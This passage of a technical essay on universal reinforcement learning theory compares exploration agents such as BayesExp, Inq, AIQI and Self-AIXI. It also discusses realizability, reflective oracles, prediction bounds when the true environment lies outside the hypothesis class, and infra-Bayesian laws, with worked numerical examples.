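This agent is known as BayesExp, and Leike later revised it. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), BayesExp computes the highest expected information gain of any policy. Information gain is the KL divergence of the weights after an experiment from the weights before it. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold ε_t, the agent follows the most informative policy for one effective horizon. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-optimal policy. The threshold gradually falls to 0.

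When ν₁ has weight 1/82 in the lever example, the entropy of the weights is about 0.066 nats, and no experiment can have a higher expected information gain. A few dozen pulls of lever A would provide most of that information. BayesExp therefore stays with lever B while the threshold is high, but returns to lever A once the threshold has fallen far enough.

The expected information gain of a plan is the weighted average, over all environments ν in M, of the KL divergence between the predictions of ν and ξ under that plan. If μ has weight w and every plan has an expected gain of at most ε_t, then the divergence between μ and ξ is at most ε_t/w under every plan. With ε_t = 0.0001 and w = 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.001 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most about 0.022. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore nearly optimal in μ whenever the agent is not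 exploring.

This step requires μ to be among the hypotheses over which the agent computes its gain. If the class contained only ξ, the gain would always be 0 and the agent would never explore.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. Its bursts of exploration become rare because the total information it can gain, averaged over the class, is at most the entropy of the prior. For example, 100 equally likely environments have an entropy of 4.6 nats, which allows on average at most 46 bursts that each gain at least 0.1 nats. But each burst lasts a whole horizon, regardless of the reward given up, so the agent's value can fall sharply every time.

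### Inq

A strongly optimal agent has to explore forever without these drops in value, which randomness makes possible. In the up-and-down example, suppose the agent takes down at each step t independently with probability t^(−1/3). The chance of a down in the near future tends to 0, so the agent's value in μ tends to ½. But the chance of three downs in a row is about 1/t. These chances have an infinite sum, so with probability 1 such runs occur infinitely often, and there is no time T from which to construct ν.

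A fixed schedule of random exploration is still not enough for every computable environment. Suppose the action down gives a reward of 1 only at steps 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the previous one. If the agent explores with probability 1/ln t, there is a more than 40% chance that it never takes down at any of these steps, in which case it misses a higher reward infinitely often.

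Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve this by making the chance of exploring depend on what the agent expects to learn. Their agent, Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step, the agent takes the next action of the m-step expedition that began k steps earlier with probability

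min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a constant and k runs from 0 to m−1. These probabilities never add up to more than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy.

The agent never commits to a whole expedition. A three-step expedition takes three separate random decisions, each with probability at most 1/36, so the chance of completing it this way can be as low as one in 46,656 even when the expected gain is large. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because committing to long expeditions would make the agent's value plummet infinitely often. In the lever example, if the weight of ν₁ has been 1/82 for a while and η is 1, the agent pulls lever A at the next step with probability about 0.3.

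Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. The prior must have finite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) for some ε > 0 instead of the usual 2^(−K(ν)).

The proof uses μ ∈ M twice. First, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, averaged over the class. In μ, this total is at most 1/w_μ times as large, where w_μ is μ's prior weight. If some expedition kept offering a substantial gain, the agent would complete it infinitely often and exceed this limit, so the gains tend to 0. This step needs only dominance. Second, the proof applies the same identity as for BayesExp, by which μ's divergence from ξ is at most the expected gain divided by μ's current weight, and that weight stays positive. The agent therefore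 learns to predict the results of every plan of m steps, and its exploration dies out.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. They also note that no computable policy, even a randomized one, can be strongly optimal in it, so Inq is incomputable for the full class, though it would be computable for finite classes.

An approximate version of the agent performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10×10 grid where one cell dispenses a reward with probability 0.75. On a 20×20 grid, it matched BayesExp and outperformed Thompson sampling. The approximate agents planned only six steps ahead, so when Thompson sampling drew an environment whose dispenser was further away, it moved at random. The other two still had an incentive to visit new cells.

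### AIQI

All of these agents learn a model of the environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a similar guarantee for an agent that doesn't learn one. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), predicts its own returns, the discounted rewards it will receive over the next H steps. For each action, it estimates the return it would get by taking that action now and then continuing with its own policy. It picks the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small constant probability τ it acts at random.

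A return-predictor takes the history and the next action and gives a probability for each possible return, with returns rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. AIQI uses Bayesian mixtures of return-predictors. It learns the return from a given step only H steps later, so it cannot update a single mixture on every return before making the next prediction. It therefore keeps N separate mixtures, with N ≥ H, and each handles every Nth step.

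Kim and Lee's main assumption is that the class behind each mixture contains the true return distribution under AIQI's own policy. They call this a grain of truth, and it amounts to realizability for return-predictors. The condition is self-referential because the policy depends on the mixtures and the true return distribution depends on the policy. They satisfy it with reflective oracles, which handle this kind of self-reference.

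**From realizability to dominance.** Let P be the true distribution of the agent's history, with the returns for one mixture inserted at the appropriate steps. Let Q be the same distribution, except that the mixture supplies the probabilities of those returns. If the true return-predictor has prior weight ω in the mixture, then Q gives every history at least ω times its probability under P, which is dominance with c = ω. P and Q assign the same probabilities to observations and rewards, so the agent needs no hypotheses about them.

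**From dominance to accurate estimates.** By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, Q merges with P along the agent's own history. Merging alone does not guarantee accurate estimates for plans the agent never follows, but AIQI takes each of the A actions with probability at least τ/A at every step, so it follows any given plan of L steps with probability at least (τ/A)^L. Because this bound stays fixed while the prediction error tends to 0, the agent's estimates become accurate along every plan of that length. When N is larger than H, all the earlier returns that a mixture requires are available some steps before its next prediction, which leaves room for these plans.

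**From accurate estimates to near-optimal actions.** Let Δ(h) be the agent's shortfall V*_μ(h) − V^π_μ(h). Let δ(h) be the amount it could gain by choosing the best single action and then returning to its own policy. Kim and Lee prove that

Δ(h) ≤ δ(h) + γ E[Δ(h′)],

where h′ is the history after one particular action. Applying this L times bounds the shortfall by the discounted sum of L one-step gains plus γ^L. AIQI picks the action with the highest estimate, so accurate estimates make these gains small at every step of the plan.

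Random actions and rounding leave a small permanent loss. Kim and Lee therefore prove strong asymptotic ε-optimality, which means that with probability 1, the limit superior of the shortfall is at most ε. The designer can adjust the agent's settings to make ε as small as desired. Kim and Lee note that Lattimore and Hutter's argument rules out this guarantee for deterministic policies if ε is below ¼.

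For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to act at random once in 1,000 steps, predict returns over 66 steps, round them to thousandths and use 104 mixtures. Random actions, rounding, rewards beyond the 66 steps, the end of the plan and remaining prediction errors then each account for a loss of at most 0.02, so the total is at most 0.1. With two actions, however, the proof guarantees this bound only once the total variation distance has fallen below about 10^(−129).

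Cohen and colleagues point out that simple random exploration is asymptotically optimal only in much more restricted classes. AIQI avoids the problem of rare opportunities by never reducing its exploration rate, but this causes a loss that never disappears. Its guarantee also applies to interacting AIQI agents. If each agent's classes contain its true return distribution, given how the others behave, their policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy.

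### Self-AIXI

AIQI developed from Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Self-AIXI has a mixture ξ over environments and a mixture ζ over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. It chooses the action with the highest value in ξ, assuming its later actions follow ζ's predictions, so unlike AIXI it does not search for the best future plan. In experiments with approximate versions of both agents, Self-AIXI outperformed AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

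Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value in ξ converges in mean to the Bayes-optimal value, under an assumption they call "sensible off-policy". It requires that, from some time on, the largest expected shortfall from this optimum that any action leads to at the next step averages less than 1/γ times the shortfall that follows the agent's own action (about 1.11 times for γ = 0.9). They conjecture that this holds except in exotic classes. To show that Self-AIXI also performs as well as AIXI in μ, they assume that ξ's predictions about AIXI's policy converge to the truth on Self-AIXI's history. Even then, AIXI itself may perform poorly in μ.

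Kim and Lee add random actions at a constant rate and prove asymptotic ε-optimality in μ itself without either assumption. Their chain of inequalities covers L steps and leaves a shortfall multiplied by γ^L, so the proof holds even if another action would lead to a much larger shortfall than the agent's own. The proof still requires μ to be in the environment class and the agent's own policy to be in the policy class. If each has prior weight 0.01, the combined mixture assigns every history at least 0.0001 times its true probability, and merging follows as before.

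### Learning from another policy's history

AIQI's guarantee applies only to histories that it generates. Kim and Lee call a policy self-optimizing if it becomes optimal on histories generated by some other, fixed policy. Hutter showed earlier that AIXI is self-optimizing whenever some policy is, but the same need not hold for AIQI.

Their counterexample consists of repeated episodes. In a two-step version, the agent receives a reward only at the end of each episode. The reward is 1 if it took action 1 both times, 0 if it took action 1 and then a different action, and 0.3 if it started with any other action. The fixed policy picks its first action at random, and after action 1 it repeats that action only 15% of the time. In its history, episodes that start with action 1 therefore earn 0.15 on average, compared with 0.3 for the rest.

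AIQI learns these averages and prefers to start with another action, so it receives a reward of about 0.3 per episode when 1 is available. A Bayes-optimal agent whose only hypothesis is the true environment would take action 1 twice. Self-AIXI is self-optimizing under an extra assumption about ζ, but Catt and colleagues have not found interesting classes that satisfy it.

### From the members to the mixture

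AIQI has no mixture over environments, but it still becomes nearly optimal in any mixture over the class for which its guarantee holds. This is because, by Kim and Lee's Lemma 4.7, a policy π that is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal in every member of M is also asymptotically ε-optimal in ξ. The result holds with probability 1 under ξ and under each member.

The proof begins with the inequality

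V*_ξ(h) − V^π_ξ(h) ≤ Σ w_ν(h) [ V*_ν(h) − V^π_ν(h) ],

where w_ν(h) is the current weight of ν. A policy's value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the members, and no policy can exceed V*_ν in any of them. If two environments have weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy falls short by 0.02 and 0.05, its shortfall in ξ is at most 0.023.

The policy's shortfall in ν needs to become small only on histories typical of ν. On histories where it does not become small, the weight of ν tends to 0 with probability 1 under ξ. Eventually, finitely many environments have almost all the weight, and the policy's shortfall in each is at most slightly above ε.

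Optimality does not transfer in the other direction, from ξ to an environment it dominates. In the door example, always taking the safe action is optimal in ξ but falls 0.4 short of the optimal value in μ. The right-hand side of the inequality is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, while the left-hand side is 0. No single policy can be optimal in both μ and μ′ before the agent knows which is true, so the optimal value in ξ is lower than the average of the optimal values in μ and μ′.

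Dogmatic priors provide a more extreme example. Leike uses them to prove that for any universal mixture ξ, there is another, ξ′, that dominates ξ but whose Bayes-optimal agent has an initial value in ξ as close as desired to the lowest any policy can achieve. One can also keep the agent fixed and change the environment. Let ν be an environment in which the first action of ξ's Bayes-optimal agent leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. In the mixture 0.99ν + 0.01ξ, that agent's initial value is at most 0.01, while any other first action is worth at least 0.99. ξ dominates this mixture too.

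### Comparison of the agents

In the table, "strong up to ε" means strong asymptotic ε-optimality.

| Agent | Assumption used | Guarantee | Exploration method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 policy | μ is in a countable class of deterministic environments; geometric discounting | Weak | Random bursts that start with probability 1/t |
| Thompson sampling | μ is in a countable class | In mean | Best policy for a randomly drawn environment, for one horizon at a time |
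| BayesExp | μ is in a countable class; the prior has finite entropy | Weak | Information-seeking bursts when the expected gain exceeds ε_t |
| Inq | μ is in a countable class; finite entropy; bounded horizon | Strong | Information-seeking actions, with a probability that depends on the expected gain |
| AIQI | The true return distribution under its own policy is in the class behind each mixture | Strong up to ε | Random actions at a constant rate |
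| Self-AIXI | μ and its own policy are in their classes; "sensible off-policy" | Converges in mean to the Bayes-optimal value in ξ | None beyond its choice of the highest-valued action |
| Self-AIXI with random actions | μ and its own policy are in their classes | Strong up to ε | Random actions at a constant rate |

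## How to judge whether either assumption can hold

Every agent in this comparison needs a class that contains the true environment, the agent's own policy or the true distribution of its returns. Experience can't confirm that the class does, because the agent's observations never contradict a hypothesis that is wrong only about untried actions. The designer has to judge beforehand whether the class could contain the truth, and how much the agent could still achieve if it doesn't.

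### Is the true environment in the class?

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its world cannot hold an exact model of that world. Such a model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. The agent's model of itself would then be as big as the whole agent, which leaves no room to model anything else. A Bayesian agent needs even more room, because it has to hold a model of every world it considers possible.

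μ may still be in the class despite this argument, because an environment in this theory gives only the probabilities of percepts. For example, an agent that controls a heater needs probabilities for thermometer readings and can ignore the positions of air molecules. The argument applies when the percepts depend on details that the agent cannot compute.

Suppose a lamp flashes according to a program that expands a secret 256-bit key into an endless sequence of bits. The class of all computable environments contains this lamp, whatever the key. But a physical agent can't test all 2²⁵⁶ keys, so its best practical hypothesis is that the flashes are fair coin tosses. This hypothesis does not dominate the true environment, even if we count a random choice of key as part of that environment. Each possible sequence then has probability at least 2⁻²⁵⁶, however long it is, while the coin hypothesis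 gives any particular sequence of n flashes probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Dominance is therefore no easier to satisfy than membership here. For a given key, a dominating prior would have to predict the flashes with finite total error, and an agent that cannot compute the flashes cannot do that.

Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that knows the correct laws of physics and the initial state of the world but can't work out most of what they imply. In one sense, the true hypothesis is in this agent's class. But Bayes' rule uses the probability that each hypothesis assigns to each percept, so the agent can't update its belief in a hypothesis if it can't calculate that hypothesis's predictions. They call this problem logical uncertainty.

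They point out that a mixture can be useful even if none of its members is true. One can regard the members as experts and their weights as the agent's trust in them. For every member ν and every history h,

−ln ξ(h | π) ≤ −ln ν(h | π) + ln(1/w_ν),

because ξ gives h at least w_ν times the probability that ν gives it. The quantity −ln ξ(h | π) is the total logarithmic loss of the mixture's predictions, so the mixture loses at most ln(1/w_ν) more than expert ν on any sequence whatsoever. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI's prior need not express a belief that the world is computable. It only requires the competing predictors to be computable.

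The inequality concerns predictions, and the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions need realizability. Sunehag and Hutter's theorem about a single optimistic prior assumes dominance instead. This is a small relaxation, because a dominating prior can always be rewritten as a mixture that includes the true environment.

### Does the environment contain the agent's equals?

Unlimited computing power would remove the problem of size, but other agents with the same power would still be a problem. Demski and Garrabrant say that realizability may be unrealistic for a single agent but is usually at least consistent. In a game, the assumption can be inconsistent. They compare this to mapping a road still under construction, when the builders will read the map and then choose a route that makes it wrong. A larger collection of maps would not help, because no map of the route can be accurate.

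AIXI has this difficulty because its class contains only environments that programs can compute or approximate from below, and AIXI itself is incomputable. If a program could calculate AIXI's predictions, another program could always return the percept that AIXI considers less probable. That environment would be in AIXI's class, so AIXI's mixture would have to dominate it, but no prior can dominate an environment built against it in this way.

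Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, considers two AIXIs playing a game against each other. Neither is a computable environment for the other, so theorems that assume μ ∈ M apply to neither. He suspects that for most classes, and perhaps all, the Bayes-optimal agent lies outside the class. Adding that agent to the class would not help, because the larger class would have a different Bayes-optimal agent.

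The agents might still learn to predict each other by luck. If dogmatic priors made both repeat one action forever, each would observe a computable sequence, and its prior would dominate the truth along its own path. A designer could not rely on this for agents that respond to each other.

### Reflective oracles

Randomness can avoid this problem. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects the opponent to choose each move with probability ⅓ can do no better than to use the same strategy, so both players' expectations can be correct. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano extended this idea to computation in 2015 with reflective oracles. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles to construct a large class that contains its own optimal agents. Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended that work.

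An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this machine, given this input, produce this output with probability above p?" The machine may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. If a machine might run forever without producing an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs and answers accordingly.

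The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.8, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If that probability were above 0.8, the oracle would always answer yes, and the machine would never output 1. If it were below 0.8, the oracle would always answer no, and the machine would always output 1. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes with probability 0.2, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.8.

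Wyeth and colleagues consider all policies that a randomized program with access to such an oracle can compute. This class contains a policy that dominates every member, which can represent a player's beliefs about an opponent. It also contains a best response to those beliefs. To compare actions a and b, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a program can construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability

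½ + ½ (V(a) − V(b))

and ask the oracle whether this is above ½. If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the program chooses a. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, but then both actions are optimal.

The convergence theorem for known games applies to infinitely repeated games with computable payoffs, where each player knows its own payoffs and sees every action. Each player must also use the dominating policy as its belief about each opponent and play an oracle-computable best response. Then, for every ε > 0, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability 1.

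In an unknown game, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1 if the game and the policies are all computable with the same oracle and each policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in the class of all oracle-computable environments. Thompson sampling meets the requirements for a policy if its prior weights add up to 1 and a program can calculate both the weights and the remaining discount sums to any desired accuracy. The players need not know at first that other players exist.

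Earlier impossibility results seemed to rule out such theorems. Foster and Young considered payoffs with small random perturbations drawn from a continuous range. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so a rational player almost never randomizes. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, players who don't randomize cannot predict each other correctly and also respond optimally. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their class is countable and excludes arbitrary real-valued perturbations. Their oracle can also shift the players' beliefs so that the two actions have exactly equal value.

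The theorems require all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people or machines in general, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's probabilities. But we cannot tell how close a guess is, so this does not provide a usable algorithm. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents based on reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power. These oracles therefore solve the problem of self-reference, but they do not let an agent smaller than its world model that world exactly.

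### Hypotheses that include the agent

In the approaches so far, each hypothesis describes the environment separately from the agent's policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with "universes", which assign probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent therefore learns about its own behaviour and its surroundings together.

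The main condition is that the agent's class contains the true universe. This combines two of the conditions for Self-AIXI, since the hypothesis must be correct about both the environment and the agent's own policy. If the class contains the true universe, the agent's predictions converge to the truth by the usual merging argument. Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles, with a prior that favours simple universes, to satisfy this condition for a class that includes all computable universes.

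A hypothesis about a universe can link the agent's choice to the choices of similar agents. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own should defect. But if the agent expects the copy to match its choice with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q if it cooperates and 0.3q + (1 − q) if it defects, so cooperating is better when q is above about 0.71.

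When the class contains the true universe, such agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to an error ε. Each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. These beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects can learn to predict mutual defection perfectly and still be wrong about what its copy would do if the agent cooperated.

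### Prediction without either assumption

If μ is neither in the class nor dominated by the mixture, the agent may still predict well, provided that some member is close enough to μ. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove a bound that covers this case. For any member ρ with weight w_ρ,

ln [μ(h | π)/ξ(h | π)] = ln [μ(h | π)/ρ(h | π)] + ln [ρ(h | π)/ξ(h | π)] ≤ ln [μ(h | π)/ρ(h | π)] + ln(1/w_ρ).

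The inequality is the same one that limits the mixture's loss relative to an expert. Averaging over the histories of n steps that π generates in μ turns the left-hand side into the total expected divergence of ξ from μ. The total expected squared error is never larger, and ρ can be any member of the class, so

total squared error after n steps ≤ min over ρ of [ ln(1/w_ρ) + D_n(μ, ρ) ],

where D_n(μ, ρ) is the total expected KL divergence of ρ from μ over those n steps. If μ is in the class, one can choose ρ = μ. The divergence is then zero, and the bound becomes the familiar ln(1/w_μ).

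The total error is also finite if D_n stays below some limit for at least one member. If D_n grows more slowly than n, the average error per step still tends to 0. For example, suppose μ is deterministic and a member gives the true percept at step t probability 1 − 1/(t+1). Its D_n is ln(n+1), which is about 13.8 after a million steps.

If D_n grows in proportion to n for every member, the bound allows a permanent error. In the lever example, let the class be {ν₁, ν₂} with equal weights, and suppose lever A actually pays with probability 0.6. The two hypotheses put this probability at 0.8 and 0.4. For each pull of lever A, the divergence is 0.105 nats for ν₁ and 0.081 nats for ν₂, so ν₂ gives the better bound:

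total squared error after n pulls ≤ 0.693 + 0.081n.

The actual error is close to this bound. If the agent keeps pulling lever A, the weight of ν₂ tends to 1 and the agent's predicted probability of a reward approaches 0.4. Since the true probability is 0.6, the squared error approaches 0.08 per pull.

These figures understate the effect on the agent's actions. With γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent eventually estimates that lever A is worth about 4, when it is actually worth 6, and switches to lever B, which is worth 5. From then on the agent predicts lever B's rewards perfectly, so it has no reason to doubt its class.

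Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can arise without realizability. Probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of averages or hidden variables may be arbitrarily wrong, and the weights may oscillate forever. The weights would oscillate here if lever A paid with probability ln 3/ln 6, or about 0.613, because both hypotheses would then be equally far from the truth. Each reward would multiply the ratio of their weights by 2 and each zero would divide it by 3, so the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio would be zero. An agent that kept pulling lever A would alternate forever between being almost certain of ν₁ and almost certain of ν₂.

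### Laplace's rule on runs of doubling length

Even a class with infinitely many members can lack a useful approximation. A uniform prior over a coin's bias leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

(number of heads so far + 1) / (number of tosses so far + 2).

If heads and tails simply alternate, this probability tends to ½. No coin describes the pattern, but ½ is the best prediction from any single coin. Suppose instead that the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 1,023 tosses there have been 341 heads, so Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about ⅓. The next 1,024 tosses are all heads, but the predicted probability reaches ½ only after 341 of them. By the end of the run it is about ⅔, and the next 2,048 tosses are all tails.

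The predictions never converge, and a predictor that guesses the more probable outcome is wrong for about the first third of every long run. The average logarithmic loss keeps moving between about 0.64 and 0.69 nats per toss, compared with 0.69 for always predicting ½.

Laplace's rule still does nearly as well as the best coin in its class. After n tosses, its total loss exceeds that coin's by at most ln(n+1) nats, which is 6.9 nats after 1,023 tosses, out of a total loss of about 650. The bound relative to the experts holds, but all the experts predict poorly. A learner whose class also contained a short program for the doubling runs would predict almost every toss.

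### When is it harder to do without realizability?

For a countable class, the bound of Veness and colleagues implies that in the long run the mixture's average divergence is no higher than that of any member, whatever the true environment. Dividing the bound by n makes the term ln(1/w_ρ) disappear as n grows. Uncountable classes are more difficult, because a mixture cannot give every member a positive weight. Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem*, compares three goals for a predictor ρ and a class C:

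- **Realizable:** ρ predicts every member of C.
- **Non-realizable:** ρ predicts every process that at least one member of C predicts.
- **Fully agnostic:** ρ predicts every process at least as well as each member of C does.

If "predicts" means that forecasts of the whole future merge with the truth in total variation, any predictor that achieves one of these goals achieves all three. Suppose a member ν predicts μ, and ρ predicts ν. Then μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ν, and ν with respect to ρ, so μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ. Ryabko also proves that the total variation distance always tends to either 0 or 1, so there are no partial successes to compare. If a suitable predictor exists, some mixture over countably many members of C is also a suitable predictor.

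Merging is so demanding that no predictor achieves it even for all possible biases of a coin. Ryabko also considers a weaker goal, which requires only that the average divergence of one-step predictions tend to 0. Under this goal, the three problems are no longer the same.

To separate the realizable and non-realizable goals, Ryabko defines one process for each infinite sequence of heads and tails. At step n, the process follows its sequence with probability 1 − 1/(n+1). Once it departs from the sequence, it tosses a fair coin forever. This eventually happens with probability 1, and the total divergence from fair coin tosses grows only logarithmically. A fair-coin model therefore predicts every process in the class.

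Each process also predicts its own sequence well, with a total divergence of ln(n+1). A predictor that achieved the non-realizable goal would therefore have to predict every sequence of heads and tails well. This is impossible because, for any predictor, some sequence always takes the outcome to which the predictor gives less probability, so the divergence is at least ln 2 per step.

Now suppose each process follows its sequence with probability ⅔ at every step until its first departure. A fair coin meets the non-realizable goal for this class, because no member predicts any fixed sequence well enough for its average divergence to tend to 0. But each member's divergence from its own sequence is only ln(3/2) (about 0.41) nats per step. The fully agnostic goal would require ρ to do at least as well on every sequence. No ρ can do this, because every ρ has a sequence on which its divergence is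 at least 0.69 nats per step.

Enlarging a class makes it more likely to contain the true process, but can remove the guarantee for when it doesn't. Ryabko shows that a single predictor can compete on any data with all stationary finite-memory processes, in which some fixed number of recent observations determines the probabilities of the next one. For the larger class of all stationary processes, where the probability of a pattern doesn't depend on when it starts, a predictor exists for the realizable goal but not for the fully agnostic one.

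### Partial hypotheses

Another approach is to let hypotheses leave some things unspecified. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel and discusses in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), takes this approach. It is intended for agents whose environment may be outside the possibilities they can consider, or may simulate what they will do.

A hypothesis in this framework is a law, which restricts the probabilities of percepts without fixing them all. For example, a law could state that lever A always pays with a probability between 0.55 and 0.8, which may change from pull to pull in any way, even an incomputable one. The replacement for realizability is that the true environment μ belongs to the set of environments that some law in the class allows. The agent does not assign probabilities within this set. Instead, it judges a policy by its lowest value in any environment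 in the set. If Λ is the set and μ ∈ Λ, then

V^π_μ ≥ min over ν in Λ of V^π_ν.

In the earlier example, where lever A gives a reward with probability 0.6 and lever B with probability 0.5, an agent with this law expects at least 0.55 per pull from lever A and chooses it, whereas the agent with hypotheses ν₁ and ν₂ chose lever B. But this advantage depends on how much the law specifies. If the law only bounded lever A's probability between 0.4 and 0.8, the worst case would be 0.4, so the agent would also choose lever B.

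Laws can also describe an opponent that predicts the agent. Suppose the agent may bet on one of two yes–no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A correct answer wins 1.10 and a wrong one loses 1. The opponent knows the answers, foresees the agent's bets and, whenever possible, asks a question that the agent will get wrong. The agent would get both questions right a quarter of the time, so it loses an average of 0.475 per bet. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses all treat the choice of question as independent of the answers expects to gain 0.05 and keeps betting. Under a law that leaves the choice of question open, betting has a negative worst-case value, so the infra-Bayesian agent declines.

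An agent that does not know which law holds must learn it. A policy's regret under a law is the best achievable worst-case value minus the policy's worst-case value, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a class of laws learnable if there are policies whose regret tends to 0 under every law in the class as γ approaches 1. If μ obeys one of these laws, an agent following such policies gets a value in μ at least as high as the best worst-case value for that law, minus an error that tends to 0. The agent's value may still be far below V*_μ.

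Laws that restrict the payments of each lever separately are always learnable. The agent can pull the lever with the best average so far and try the others more and more rarely. If the true law guarantees that lever A averages at least 0.55, the lever the agent prefers will also average at least 0.55 in the long run. Kosoy proved a similar result for laws with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other in every environment the law allows. Classes like the one in the heaven-and-hell example are not learnable, so infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of traps.

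According to the essay, the current guarantees are weak. Suppose each press of a red button adds a loss of 1, each dark observation adds a loss of 3, and the button has no effect on the observations. One policy presses the button until the observations first stop alternating between dark and light, then never presses it again. In an environment where they always alternate, this policy incurs an avoidable loss of 1 at every step.

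If each law limits only the probability of a dark observation at each step, this policy still has low regret under every law. Either the pattern soon breaks or the law allows an environment that is always dark. The loss per step is 3 in the dark environment but only 2.5 in the alternating one (1.5 from the observations and 1 from the button), so the policy's mistake does not affect its worst case.

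More detailed laws can rule out such mistakes even when none of them describes μ completely. Suppose the observation at step n is dark exactly when n is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. A law might require light observations at all multiples of 4 and 9 and leave the rest open. An environment that is dark at all the remaining steps gives a loss of 2 per step. The square-free pattern gives about 1.82, but if it made the policy press the red button, the loss would rise to 2.82. Such a policy would have high regret under the law. The essay presents this as the main hope for the framework, since a manageable set of laws might approximate real environments well enough to exclude serious failures.

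An agent may also have no useful guidance when things go better than its laws can explain. It expects the worst in everything its laws leave open, so it treats a long run of unexplained good luck as almost impossible under all of them. A policy can then behave badly after such a run with little effect on its regret. One proposed remedy is to add laws that limit the average loss from everything the agent does not model. But if such a law applies to periods of a fixed length, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations will eventually violate it. If it applies to the agent's whole discounted lifetime, it must depend on γ, which the definition of learnability does not allow.
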